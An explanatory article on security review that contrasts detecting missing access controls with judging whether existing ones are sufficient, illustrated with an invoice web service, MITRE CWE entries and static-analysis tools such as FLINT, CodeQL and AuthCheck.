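# Detecting missing security controls compared with judging the controls that are present

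## Missing, incorrect and insufficient controls

A security control is code or configuration meant to prevent, limit or record misuse of a computer system. Examples are a website's password prompt and the line in a program that stops one customer from seeing another's bill. A security reviewer, which may be a person, an analysis tool, a test or a language model, can check whether a program lacks a control it needs or whether the controls it has are good enough. Practitioners often say that checks for missing controls are more reliable. This matters more now that coding agents (language models that use tools to write and edit code in a repository, largely unattended) produce a good deal of software and tend to leave controls out altogether.

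### Five controls in an invoice service

Take a small web service that keeps invoices. A customer logs in with a password, and the service gives the browser a session cookie, a random token that the browser sends back with every later request so that the service can tie the request to that customer. The program responds on four routes, a route being an HTTP method together with an address:

- `POST /login` checks the password and starts the session.
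- `GET /invoices/{id}` shows one invoice.
- `POST /invoices/{id}/pay` pays it from the customer's stored card.
- `DELETE /invoices/{id}` deletes it.

The service also has a policy, which states who may do what. Customers whose accounts are in good standing may read, pay and delete their own invoices, and nobody may access anyone else's.

*Authentication* establishes who is making a request. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines it as verifying that an actor has a specific real-world identity. The invoice service authenticates users by password at login and by cookie afterwards. Without authentication, anybody who can reach the address can use the function behind it, with that function's privileges.

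*Authorization* comes next and determines whether the identified user may perform a given action. Its most demanding form is object-level authorization, which checks whether the user may perform that action on a particular record. Without it, a customer with a valid login can try successive invoice numbers and read, pay or delete any invoice they find.

*Rate limiting* caps how many requests one client or account can make in a given time. Without a limit on `POST /login`, an attacker can guess millions of passwords or try a list stolen from another site. If a resource-intensive route has no limit, an attacker can exhaust the server or run up its owner's bill.

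*Security logging* records events such as failed logins, refused requests and deletions, with the time and the account. Leaving it out does not by itself let an attacker in, but it gives an attacker more time, because nobody notices the break-in while it is happening. Afterwards, nobody can work out which invoices the attacker read.

*CSRF protection* guards against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request. The browser attaches the session cookie even to requests that another site triggers, unless the cookie's settings forbid it. A malicious page can therefore contain a hidden form that posts to `/invoices/812/pay`, and if the owner of invoice 812 visits the page while logged in, the payment goes through. The request passes authentication and authorization because it comes from the owner's browser. The usual defence is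 a secret token that the service includes in its own pages and requires with each request that changes something. Another site cannot forge a valid request because it has no way to read the token.

### How MITRE separates the three words

The common vocabulary for such flaws comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of weakness in software and hardware that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Version 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

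In the glossary, "missing" describes "a behavior that the developer has not attempted to perform", and "incorrect" describes one that the developer attempted but got wrong. The distinction does not depend on how serious the resulting weakness is, and an incorrect check can be as useless as no check at all.

MITRE reserves "insufficient" for a property whose strength varies by degree and depends on context. Its example is randomness. A random number generator good enough to pick a greeting may be far too weak to make a cryptographic key. By contrast, a weakness that allows a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) is incorrect in every context. The term "improper" covers missing, insufficient and incorrect. MITRE acknowledges that it used "missing" and "insufficient" inconsistently in early versions of the catalogue, and older entries may not follow the definitions.

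For judging a reviewer's verdicts, the sliding scale matters less than whether the control works. It is simpler to call a control *insufficient* if it is present but lets through something it should stop, and *sufficient* if it stops everything the policy forbids at the place it guards. This definition of insufficient covers both of MITRE's terms. For example, a login limit of ten thousand attempts a minute is insufficient, and so is an ownership check that compares the wrong field.

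MITRE's *CWE-862*, missing authorization, covers a product that performs no authorization check when someone tries to access a resource or perform an action. In one of its examples, a PHP function looks up an employee's record by name. The function uses a prepared statement, which prevents an attacker from inserting database commands through the name, so the programmer evidently knew about that danger. But the function never checks whether the person making the request is allowed to see employee records.

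MITRE's *CWE-863*, incorrect authorization, covers products that check authorization but do it wrongly. The example is a medical records program that reads the user's role from a cookie and displays the patient's history if the role is "Reader". The programmer expected only the server to set this cookie, and gave it a two-hour expiry. But users control their own cookies, so an attacker can write "Reader" into one and pass the check. The code looks well defended on a quick reading because it has a role, a comparison and a refusal message, but the fault lies in where the role comes from.

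The two entries also differ in when the mistake occurs during development. MITRE attributes missing authorization to omission, meaning the design never included the security measure, and incorrect authorization to realization, meaning the design included the measure but developers implemented it incorrectly.

MITRE's *CWE-306*, missing authentication for a critical function, covers products that lack any authentication for functions that require a provable identity or consume a significant amount of resources. In one of its examples, from 2021, a researcher found 86 cloud storage buckets that anyone could open without a login. The buckets held data that the company PeopleGIS kept for US municipalities, and they exposed more than 1,000 gigabytes in 1.6 million files, including tax documents and pictures of driver's licences.

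MITRE also ranks weaknesses every year. The latest ranking, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), includes most of the entries that matter for the five controls. One of them, CWE-639, is a narrower form of incorrect authorization in which a user reaches someone else's record by changing the identifier in a request. The last column shows the number of vulnerabilities of each type in KEV, the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

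| Entry | Weakness | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2024 | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-352 | Cross-site request forgery | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| CWE-862 | Missing authorization | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| CWE-863 | Incorrect authorization | 17 | 18 | 4 |
| CWE-306 | Missing authentication for critical function | 21 | 25 | 11 |
| CWE-639 | Authorization bypass through user-controlled key | 24 | 30 | 0 |
| CWE-770 | Allocation of resources without limits or throttling | 25 | 26 | 0 |
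| CWE-778 | Insufficient logging | not in the top 25 | | |

CWE-770 is the entry under which a missing rate limit would normally fall.

Missing authorization ranks fourth and incorrect authorization seventeenth, but this does not prove that programmers forget authorization more often than they get it wrong. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the ranks are based on 39,080 public vulnerability records from June 2024 to June 2025, and a flaw enters those records only after somebody has found and reported it. If missing checks are easier to find, that alone will raise their rank. Rank is also a poor guide to what attackers use. Missing authentication ranks 21st and has eleven exploited cases, while missing authorization ranks fourth and has none. Logging failures are probably absent from the list because they give an attacker nothing to exploit directly, so few people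 report them as vulnerabilities.

### Three versions of the delete route

The same distinction fits into a few lines of the invoice service, written here in Python. In the *unchecked* version the route deletes whatever number arrives:

```python
@app.delete("/invoices/<int:id>")
def delete_invoice(id):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", [id])
    return "", 204
```

The *permission-only* version adds two controls. `current_user()` reads the session cookie and rejects the request if nobody is logged in. The next line checks whether the account has permission to delete invoices, which every customer in good standing has but suspended accounts lack.

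```python
@app.delete("/invoices/<int:id>")
def delete_invoice(id):
    user = current_user()
    if not user.may("delete_invoices"):
        abort(403)
    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", [id])
    return "", 204
```

Strangers and suspended customers now get nowhere. But a customer who owns invoice 811 can send `DELETE /invoices/812`, and the service will delete another customer's invoice, because no line connects the user to the record. The *ownership-checked* version makes that connection inside the database query:

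```python
@app.delete("/invoices/<int:id>")
def delete_invoice(id):
    user = current_user()
    if not user.may("delete_invoices"):
        abort(403)
    result = db.execute(
        "DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND owner_id = ?",
        [id, user.id])
    if result.rowcount == 0:
        abort(404)
    return "", 204
```

If invoice 812 belongs to someone else, the query matches no row and the customer gets a "not found" response. This version's authorization is sufficient under the policy above.

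The unchecked version is a case of CWE-862, missing authorization. The permission-only version is harder to classify because MITRE puts similar examples in different categories. MITRE's *CWE-639* describes a very similar program, which fetches an invoice by its number. The program's interface offers users only their own invoices, but an attacker can bypass the interface and request any number. MITRE places this entry under CWE-863, incorrect authorization. But MITRE's examples of CWE-862 include a bulletin board that checks a user's password and then displays any private message whose number the user supplies. Both programs have the same fault, which is that they don't compare the record's owner with the user.

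Which label fits depends on what the reviewer counts as the control. An *obligation* is a place in the program that requires a given control, such as a route or a database write. If the obligation is written as "the delete route needs authorization", the permission-only version has an insufficient control. If it is written as "the delete route needs object-level authorization", the same code has a missing control. So any comparison of how well reviewers handle missing and insufficient controls depends partly on how specific the requirements are.

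### Reviewers and their verdicts

Reviewers do this work in several ways. Static analysis examines code without running it, typically by modelling how data and control flow through the program and searching that model for dangerous patterns. Dynamic testing runs the program, sends it requests and observes the responses. For example, a test might log in as a customer and try to delete an invoice that the customer does not own. A language model can also review the code as text, often with the documentation and neighbouring files, and write its findings in prose. It can pick up intentions from names and comments that a fixed rule would miss, but it is not guaranteed to follow every path through the program and may give a different answer on a second run.

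Following every path matters because of complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every access to every protected object, on every path. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A perfect check on the delete route does not satisfy it if a forgotten administration page also deletes invoices without a check. MITRE describes a typical violation of this principle, in which a program authenticates users on one network port and then opens a second port without authentication, on the assumption that only the authenticated party will connect there. The catalogue lists failures of complete mediation as CWE-638, under missing authorization.

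MITRE's detection notes, which are expert judgements rather than measurements, give the claim about absence a little support. MITRE rates static analysis "Limited" for both missing and incorrect authorization, but for different reasons. For missing authorization, it warns that some functions are open to everybody by design, so a tool that looks for absent checks may raise false alarms. For incorrect authorization, it warns that even a tool customised to recognise a program's own scheme might not be able to tell whether an attacker can get around it. The listed techniques also differ slightly. MITRE lists an ordinary source code analyser as giving partial coverage of missing authorization, but for incorrect authorization it lists only an analyser configured for the particular context as doing so. MITRE does rate static analysis "High" for CWE-639, which is clearly an insufficient control,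 but that rating deserves little weight because the accompanying text describes data-flow analysis in general, and MITRE claims only that it finds "some instances".

Reviewers are usually measured by *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall*, the share of real flaws that raise an alarm. Suppose a program has 200 routes, and 20 of them lack an authorization check that they need. A reviewer raises 25 alarms, and 15 of these point to routes that lack the check. Precision is 15 out of 25, or 60 percent, and recall is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. A reviewer can increase precision but lower recall by flagging only blatant cases, or do the reverse by flagging every route.

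The reliability of a reviewer's approvals is measured separately from the reliability of alarms, as the share of approved controls that really are sufficient. If 90 of 100 existing controls are sound, a reviewer who approves all 100 without reading them is right 90 percent of the time but finds none of the ten unsound ones. The share therefore means little unless we also know how many controls were sound to begin with and how many of the unsound ones the reviewer caught.

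The claim to be tested is that a reviewer's verdict "this control is missing" is right more often than its verdict "this control is adequate". A control is missing when a place requires it and nobody attempted it there, and it is adequate only when it stops everything that the policy forbids at that place.

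## Why absence and sufficiency are different questions

It is roughly true, as people expect, that "missing" is a safer verdict than "adequate", because it depends mostly on how a program is laid out, whereas "adequate" depends on everything the program might do. But this advantage holds only under certain conditions, and some of it comes from comparing finding a flaw with the different task of proving that there is none.

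### Missing controls as paths through a program

In a control-flow graph of a program, each node is a statement or a short run of statements, and an arrow leads from one node to another if execution can pass directly between them in that direction. The graph is finite even if the program can receive an endless variety of requests. A control is missing if some path leads from an entry point, such as a web route, to a sensitive operation, such as a deletion, without passing through any node that the reviewer recognises as the required check.

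Suppose the programmer of the invoice service adds a shortcut for drafts, on the theory that a draft doesn't belong to anybody yet:

```python
@app.delete("/invoices/<int:id>")
def delete_invoice(id):
    user = current_user()                                  # A
    if request.args.get("draft") != "1":                   # B
        if not owns(user, id):                             # C
            abort(404)
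    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", [id])  # D
    return "", 204
```

Execution can reach the deletion through A, B, C, D or through A, B, D. To check whether any path skips the ownership check, a tool removes node C from the graph and searches for a path from A to D. The path A, B, D remains, and a customer can take it by adding `?draft=1` to the address, whether or not the invoice is a draft. The search visits each node and each arrow at most once, so it stays fast on large programs.

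One node *dominates* another if every path from the entry to the second node passes through the first. Here `current_user()` dominates the deletion, so authentication is in place. The ownership check C does not dominate it, because the draft branch bypasses C. Suppose the programmer repairs the route by adding a check E to the draft branch, which confirms that the user created the draft. Neither C nor E dominates the deletion, since each covers only one branch, but removing both nodes leaves no path to it, so together they form a *cut*. Complete mediation requires a cut, and a tool that looked only for a single dominating check would raise a false alarm on the repaired route.

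By this definition, a control can be missing on one path through a route even if a check guards the others. The same search works across functions if the tool joins their graphs wherever one function calls another. A forgotten administration page then appears as a second entry point that leads to the deletion. The survey *Software Vulnerability Analysis Across Programming Language and Program Representation Landscapes* (2025) lists such graphs and data-flow analysis among the usual static methods for finding missing checks.

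Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, measured how much the execution path matters. In their tool, FLINT, a language model lists the data accesses and checks in each endpoint (a function that serves requests), and a conventional program then verifies each check against the code. Where two branches meet, the verifier keeps only the facts that hold on both. On 69 endpoints whose developers had publicly fixed an access-control flaw, FLINT flagged 61 of the vulnerable versions. With the path analysis switched off, so that a valid check counted wherever it appeared, it flagged 49. The other twelve contained a valid check that execution could avoid or reach too late. Path analysis also increased false alarms. Averaged over repositories, FLINT wrongly flagged 27 percent of repaired versions with it and 17 percent without.

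Some false alarms are built into the method, because a graph can contain paths that no request can take. If line B tested a setting that is always off in production, the graph would still contain the path A, B, D. So when a path avoids the checks, somebody still has to find out whether a request can follow it. Finding no such path is more conclusive, because it means that no execution avoids the checks, provided the graph includes every possible step.

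### Sufficient controls and the unwritten policy

A control is sufficient if, for every request *r* and every state *s* of the stored data, the service carries out *r* in state *s* only when the policy allows it. Ten thousand customers and a hundred thousand invoices make a billion customer-invoice pairs, and changes in state, such as a suspended account, add more cases. Nobody can try every pair, but one observation can cover them all. In the ownership-checked version of the delete route, the condition `owner_id = ?` limits every deletion to the user's own rows.

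The policy is a bigger obstacle. The permission-only version doesn't show whether customers may delete each other's invoices. The same code would be correct in an accounting office where any clerk with the permission may delete any invoice. Capobianco, Petracca and colleagues (2017) point out more generally in *Techniques to Identify Bugs in Authorization* that correct enforcement depends on things outside the program text, including the policy and the inputs that an adversary controls. *A Survey of Prevent and Detect Access Control Vulnerabilities* (2023) describes tools that get around an unwritten policy by treating the application's normal behaviour as the specification. This can expose a route that departs from the rest, but it misses a flaw that every route shares, because the flaw becomes part of the specification.

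Even a complete written policy would not make the question mechanical. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The following contrived check shows why sufficiency falls under the theorem:

```python
def may_delete(user, invoice):
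    if user.id == invoice.owner_id:
        return True
    run(P)
    return True
```

Here `P` is any program that takes no input. An owner gets through at once. A stranger gets through if `P` eventually finishes, and otherwise waits forever. So the check is sufficient exactly when `P` never finishes, and a tool that always judged sufficiency correctly would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

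Nobody writes checks like this, and a reviewer can still be right about `owner_id = ?`. The theorem rules out a tool that always gives an answer and is always right. It also applies to missing controls when the question is about behaviour. If `run(P)` came before an unguarded deletion, no general method could tell whether any request ever reached the deletion. Absence is decidable on the graph only because the graph does not record whether a request can follow a given path.

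Designers of practical tools have also given up on judging sufficiency for practical reasons. *ACMiner* (2019) describes a tool that extracts authorization checks from Android's middleware. The designers first represented the checks as full logical expressions, but they could not extract some kinds of check without a more complex analysis. They ended up comparing only whether an authorization check existed for each entry point.

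*Beyond Sensitive APIs* (Deng, Hao and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach with CALLIX, a tool that examines how preinstalled Android apps share data with other apps. The paper separates *coverage*, whether some restriction applies to the operation and its data, from *sufficiency*, whether that restriction rests on something an attacker cannot control or forge. A check that relies on the identity a caller claims for itself provides coverage without sufficiency. The sufficiency criterion makes the same assumption about the attacker for every app, so it doesn't require a separate policy for each one. It would be too coarse for the invoice service, where the attacker is a legitimate customer with a genuine session.

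### What settles each verdict

| Verdict | What has to be true | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Some path avoids every check | The path, and a request that follows it |
| Present on every path | No path avoids the checks | A cut in a complete graph |
| Insufficient | The check lets some forbidden request through | That request |
| Sufficient | The policy allows every request that gets through | A proof relative to the policy |

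One example is enough to prove that a control is missing or that it is insufficient, and in practice the example looks much the same for both. FLINT found a business-intelligence platform that lets users delete their access tokens (credentials for programs). The deletion route calls a permission library but always identifies the caller as the token's owner. To prove the flaw, Yang and colleagues set up two accounts with the lowest role and sent one `DELETE` request from the first account for the second account's token. The service reported success and the token stopped working. For comparison, they also sent a request from the first account to the neighbouring route that renews tokens, and that route refused access to the same token. A successful request is a bypass only if the policy forbids it, and the refusal showed that the policy forbids users access to each other's tokens.

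The researchers confirmed 112 previously unknown flaws with working exploits against local copies of the applications. In 40 of them the endpoint had no check, and in 41 it checked the wrong object. Once somebody has found the damaging request, confirming an insufficient control takes no more work than confirming a missing one, but the search for that request differs. For a missing control, the gap in the graph shows where to look, whereas a bypass may need a particular combination of values that can't be inferred from the layout of the code.

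No single example can show that a control is sufficient. If a computer can evaluate the policy, a tester could work through all possible requests, giving each a little more time in every round, and would eventually find a bypass if one existed. If none exists, the tester never finishes, because however many attacks fail, there are always more to try.

This also affects researchers' evidence. Deng and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 paths, half of them vulnerable, by having two analysts try to write and run an exploit for every path. The analysts agreed on 497 paths. A working exploit proves that a path is vulnerable, but the label on a safe path depends partly on two people having failed to exploit it.

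A proof of sufficiency has to state its assumptions, as FLINT's does. FLINT clears an access only after establishing from the code that a suitable check precedes it on every path. That guarantee depends on five assumptions. One is that a permission function that passes the tool's tests actually decides whether this user may access this record. Another is that a query restricted to certain rows gives the user the level of access that the language model attributed to it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both depend on the application's policy. When the verifier can neither confirm nor refute a check, FLINT reports a "lead", meaning that the question is unresolved.

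### Four judgements at 95 percent

A different argument for distrusting "adequate" needs no theory of computation. A verdict that depends on several judgements is wrong more often than any one of them. Yang and colleagues' definition of object-level authorization supplies a convenient list. On every path, the check must act for the logged-in user, concern the record that the program accesses, end the request when it fails, and be strong enough for the operation. (A permission to read, for example, is too weak for a deletion.) If a reviewer gets each of these right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are right with probability

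0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. A reviewer who misunderstands what `user` contains may get both the first and the last judgement wrong, and a confusing function will cause several errors at once. All four judgements would be right 95 percent of the time if the errors always occurred together, and 80 percent of the time if they never did. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure near the bottom of that range.

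Another problem with the 81 percent figure is that it measures the chance that the reviewer's whole analysis is correct, not the chance that an approval is correct. Suppose again that 90 of 100 controls are sound, and that each of the other ten fails exactly one of the four conditions. The reviewer approves about 73 of the 90 sound controls. To approve an unsound one, the reviewer has to miss its fault and judge the other three conditions correctly. This happens about 4 percent of the time, so on average fewer than one of the ten unsound controls is approved, and more than 99 percent of approvals are right. Most of the errors are rejections. The reviewer rejects about 17 sound controls and nine or ten unsound ones, so only 36 percent of the "insufficient" verdicts are right. Taken at face value, the compounding argument therefore predicts a reviewer who rejects too many sound controls but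 rarely approves an unsound one.

That prediction assumes that reviewers are as likely to reject something good as to accept something bad. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that a language model without a clear criterion is much more likely to accept something bad. In one configuration, the model received the relevant code and categories of sensitive data but no definition of a sufficient check. It treated any check as adequate, passing 109 of the 250 vulnerable paths and wrongly flagging only 8 of the 250 safe ones. Its alarms were right 95 percent of the time, but its verdicts of "safe" were right only 69 percent of the time. After the researchers added the sufficiency criterion, the model passed 20 vulnerable paths and flagged 17 safe ones, so its alarms were right 93 percent of the time and its verdicts of "safe" 92 percent.

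This result shows the supposed asymmetry directly, but asking a better question removed nearly all of it. The result is limited because the alarms covered insufficient controls as well as missing ones. Also, most paths in real code are safe, so approvals would look better there and alarms would look worse.

### When absence is the easier question

One could object that absence is the harder question, because "no check anywhere" is a claim about every place where a check could be. An ownership check for the invoice service might sit in the route, in a decorator above it, in code that runs before every request, in a shared function, in the query or in a database rule. If a reviewer reads each of these six places correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, all six readings are right only 74 percent of the time.

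A successful attack proves that there is a flaw, but not whether the control is missing or inadequate. If a customer manages to delete invoice 812, the server's response is the same whether the route has no check or a useless one. Only a search of the code can show that nobody tried to implement the control.

Calling a control missing means claiming both that a place requires it and that no instance of it guards that place. Absence is therefore the easier question when the reviewer can see everywhere the control could be, recognises every form it can take, and knows that it is required. If all three conditions hold, only a finite search remains, which a machine can do without tiring, and the 74 percent figure no longer applies. If any of them fails, the verdict can be wrong however carefully the reviewer searches.

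Suppose the ownership check runs before every request, but in a separate file, and the reviewer sees only the file containing the delete route, which has no check of its own. The reviewer wrongly reports a missing control because the search began partway along the execution path, after the check. The reviewer can make the opposite error by relying on the check in the other file after a configuration change has stopped the live system from running it.

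A reviewer who sees all the code can still fail to recognise the control. The ownership-checked version has no `if` that compares the user with the owner, because the database query makes the comparison. Lu, Pakki and Wu (2019), in *Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences*, searched the Linux kernel for missing checks, which they defined partly as conditional statements with at least two branches. That definition suits a kernel with more than 400,000 security checks, but a tool that applied it to the invoice service would overlook the condition in the query and report a flaw that isn't there. Controls are especially hard to recognise in web applications. Son, Shmatikov and McKinley note in *FixMeUp* that each application typically enforces access control with its own hand-written logic, and their repair tool needs a high-level specification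 to start from. Recognising too much is just as bad. A tool that accepts any mention of `current_user()` as authorization will not report the permission-only version or many worse ones.

These failures appear in CALLIX's false alarms. Deng and colleagues checked 492 of its reports and found that 24 were wrong. In seven cases, the static analysis missed a control that ran asynchronously or in another thread. In nine, the language model misjudged the purpose of a branch, and in the other eight it misjudged whether a protection was sufficient.

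A reviewer must also decide whether a given place in the code needs the control at all. `POST /login` cannot require authentication, because its users have not logged in yet. A reviewer who expects authentication on every route will flag it anyway, while one who assumes that every unguarded route is meant to be public will miss a route that exports every invoice and was left unguarded by mistake. The missing check looks the same in both routes, so searching the code cannot show which one needs it.

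Absence checks therefore need a policy too, although they can work with a less detailed one. A list of the controls each route requires is enough, whereas judging the delete route's authorization also requires the policy's rules on suspended accounts and ownership. AuthCheck, a tool that Piskachev and colleagues presented at the program-analysis workshop TAPAS (2019), looks for missing authentication, missing authorization and incorrect authorization in Java web applications, and it needs a written access specification for all three. For each path, it tracks whether the program has authenticated the user and then authorized them, and it reports an error if execution reaches a critical method before the required checks or with the wrong role.

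The designers also calculated upper bounds on the computation needed to decide which methods are critical. For missing authentication, the bound is the number of methods times the number of protected resources. For missing authorization, an application with *g* user groups multiplies this by 2^*g*, because the tool may have to try every combination of groups. The bound for incorrect authorization is twice that for missing authorization. With three groups, the factors are 1, 8 and 16. So once the policy is written as a table of roles, finding a wrong authorization check takes at most about twice as much computation as finding a missing one. But such a table cannot express the rule that customers may delete only their own invoices, which the permission-only version breaks.

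## How tools detect a missing control

To report a missing control, a tool needs a source that specifies which places require one, and that source largely determines which missing controls the tool overlooks. AuthCheck uses a specification written for the application, but few projects have one. Other tools apply a general rule that their makers wrote for all applications, or infer a rule from the rest of the code. Testers can also try the attack on the running program without examining the code.

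### Rules written in advance

CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, turns source code into a database and runs queries against it, each looking for one kind of flaw. GitHub's *Missing rate limiting* documents a query for JavaScript web programs. The query checks route handlers, the functions that respond to requests on a route. It looks for handlers that do resource-intensive work, such as reading files, running operating-system commands or using a database, with no limit on how often clients can call them.

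Suppose somebody rewrites part of the invoice service in Express, a JavaScript web framework:

```javascript
app.post('/login', checkPassword);        // reads the database
app.get('/version', showVersion);         // returns a constant
app.use(rateLimit({ windowMs: 60000, max: 60 }));
app.get('/invoices/:id', showInvoice);    // reads the database
```

`app.use` installs *middleware*, a function that Express runs before any handler registered further down. This middleware allows each client 60 requests in 60,000 milliseconds, or one a second on average. Applying the rule by hand takes four steps:

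1. List the routes and their handlers. There are three.
2. Look for expensive work in each handler. `checkPassword` and `showInvoice` use the database. `showVersion` does not, so it needs no limit.
3. Work out which middleware runs before each remaining handler. The limiter runs before `showInvoice`, but it comes too late for `checkPassword`.
4. Report every expensive handler that has no limiter in front of it, which here means `POST /login`.

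The alarm correctly flags the route where an attacker would guess passwords. A reviewer who only searched the file for `rateLimit` would have found the term and stopped looking.

CodeQL needs a model of the framework for the middle two steps. GitHub's *Class ExpensiveAction* describes the part of its library that represents resource-intensive operations. *Member predicate RateLimitingMiddleware::getRoutingNode* describes the part that ties a limiter to a node in the program's routing. The query raises a false alarm if the library does not recognise a hand-written limiter, and it misses a real flaw if the library does not recognise a resource-intensive operation.

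The query checks only whether a rate limiter is present, not how strict the limit is. In the repaired example in GitHub's documentation, a comment gives the limit as five requests a minute, but the code below it allows 100 requests in 15 minutes, an average of nearly seven a minute. A client could also send all 100 in the first second. To judge whether this limit is adequate, a reviewer would need to know which figure the programmer intended and how many requests the server can handle.

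GitHub's *Missing CSRF middleware* documents a similar query, which applies when a site authenticates its users by cookie and has a handler that changes something. In its example, a program installs session middleware and then accepts a `POST` request to change the user's email address. Adding one line that installs CSRF middleware fixes it. The cookie condition matters because browsers don't attach secret keys to request headers on their own, so a service that expects a key there doesn't have this problem.

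GitHub labels both queries "high" precision and runs both by default. According to GitHub's *CodeQL query help for JavaScript and TypeScript*, queries with slightly lower precision go into an optional set. GitHub assigns these labels itself, and the documentation gives no measurements to support them.

Django, a web framework for Python, has an even simpler check. A Django project lists its middleware in a setting called `MIDDLEWARE`, and a function in Django's *csrf.py* returns a warning if the CSRF middleware isn't in that list. This check is almost impossible to get wrong, but it is narrow. Programmers can exempt individual routes from CSRF protection, and a project that exempts all of them still passes.

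The same file contains a check on the strength of the control, which warns if the middleware is present but the project hasn't restricted the CSRF cookie to encrypted connections. This check is as mechanical as the one for absence, because Django's developers decided in advance what a safe setting is. They could do so because every project needs the same setting, whereas no framework developer can know who owns an invoice.

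Django's *System check framework* lets projects add their own checks. The invoice service's team could write one that reports any route without a login requirement, except those on a list of public routes. That list would contain only `POST /login`, and anyone who added a public route later would have to add it to the list.

A control can be installed on a route and still not run for every request, so even a complete list of routes and middleware can be misleading. GitHub's *Case-sensitive middleware path* describes one way this happens in Express, which ignores case in plain-text paths but treats regular expressions (patterns for matching text) as case-sensitive by default. If the login check applies to the pattern `/^\/invoices/` and the route is `'/invoices/:id'`, a request for `/INVOICES/812` reaches the route without passing the login check. GitHub has a separate query for this mistake,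 since a rule that only looked for an installed login check would miss it.

### Following the order of calls

Typestate analysis checks whether a program performs operations in a permitted order. It usually tracks a single object, such as a file that the program must close after writing to it. The analysis gives the object a set of states and follows each path through the program, changing the state at each relevant call. It reports an error if a path leads to a forbidden state.

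AuthCheck, the tool from the TAPAS workshop, applies this idea to how the whole program handles a request. Its states are "not authenticated", "authenticated" and "authorized", and calls to the authentication and authorization functions move the request from one to the next.

Piskachev and colleagues give the example of a small task manager in Spring, a Java framework. The specification allows only administrators to create tasks, but the developer's configuration lets ordinary users create them too. An authorization call precedes the task-creation method on every path, so a search for missing calls finds nothing. AuthCheck detects the mistake because it compares the group in the configuration with the one in the specification.

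In a Spring application, the framework performs security checks and then calls the application's methods indirectly. An ordinary call graph, which records which functions each function calls, therefore lacks the connection between the check and the method. AuthCheck reads the application's security configuration and adds this connection to the graph. For example, if the configuration requires authorization for an address, AuthCheck connects the authorization function to the method that handles requests to that address.

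A verdict about such a route is therefore only as reliable as AuthCheck's reading of the configuration, and Spring lets programmers write the same rule in many ways. They can put the first part of an address on a class and the rest on its methods, or leave out the HTTP method and rely on the default. AuthCheck's parser did not support all of these options. Following paths is more useful deeper in the program, where a correctly configured route may call a method that requires higher privileges than the user has.

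The evaluation was small. Piskachev and colleagues tested AuthCheck on FredBet, an open-source football betting site that had no access specification although its developers had been working on it since 2015. They wrote a specification from the existing code and inserted four kinds of mistake into one part of the program, and AuthCheck found them. The tool had been designed to detect those same four kinds, so the result shows that it works as intended, but not how many natural mistakes it would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

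### Learning the rule from other code

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues proposed that a tool could learn a program's rules from its code. Operating systems such as Linux contain many rules that nobody has written down, but most of the code follows them. The researchers wrote templates such as "security check Y protects operation X". Their method fills in X and Y with candidates from the code and counts how often X occurs with and without Y before it. If the check nearly always comes first, the few exceptions are probably mistakes.

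To rank the exceptions, they used a standard statistic for proportions:

z = (*e*/*n* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of places where the operation occurs, *e* is the number where the check precedes it, and *p*₀ is the expected rate, which they usually set at 0.9. The result gives the distance between the observed rate and the expected rate in standard errors. If 48 of 50 routes check ownership, the observed rate is 0.96 and

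z = (0.96 − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.06 / 0.0424 ≈ 1.4.

With 480 out of 500 routes the rate is the same, but z rises to about 4.5 because there is more evidence. A person reads the alarms from the highest z downwards and stops when too many are false. The researchers first tried a fixed cut-off, but a low one produced too many false alarms and a high one left nothing interesting.

The researchers applied the statistic to a related omission, in which code doesn't check the result of a function that can fail. In the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems, they found 195 such bugs and 37 false alarms, so 84 percent of the alarms they counted were correct. That figure depends on where they stopped reading, because alarms further down the list are less reliable. In 116 of the 195 cases, they had not known beforehand that the function could fail, so they could not have written a rule for it.

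But if none of the 50 routes checks ownership, the observed rate is zero and z is about −21, so all 50 flaws rank at the bottom of the list, where nobody looks. In practice, the tool infers no rule and reports nothing to the reviewer.

Engler and colleagues also suggest calculating the statistic for the opposite rule, since a pattern of not doing something can be informative too. For missing ownership checks, this can make matters worse:

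| Routes that check ownership | z for "routes must check" | z for "routes must not check" |
|---|---|---|
| 48 of 50 | 1.4 | −20.3 |
| 25 of 50 | −9.4 | −9.4 |
| 1 of 50 | −20.7 | 1.9 |
| 0 of 50 | −21.2 | 2.4 |

If only one route checks ownership, that route looks like the mistake and ranks higher than the two unprotected routes in the first row. This ranking is reasonable for operating system functions, where a check that few others perform often means that the programmer misunderstood the function. In the invoice service, however, the route with the ownership check is correct and the routes without it are wrong.

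The method assumes that programmers are usually right, and it works best when many programmers work independently. In Linux, hundreds or thousands of developers contribute code, so one developer's oversight stands out against the others' habits. If one person who has never heard of CSRF writes all 50 routes, CSRF protection will probably be missing from every one. The same can happen if a coding agent writes them all in one session. The formula counts the routes as 50 independent pieces of evidence, although they all reflect one author's mistake.

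Engler and colleagues offer a partial remedy, based on the principle that a security check must protect something. If a program defines a check and the analysis cannot find any operation that it consistently protects, either the program or the analysis is wrong. This would expose a function that checks ownership if somebody wrote it and forgot to call it, but it doesn't help if nobody wrote the function.

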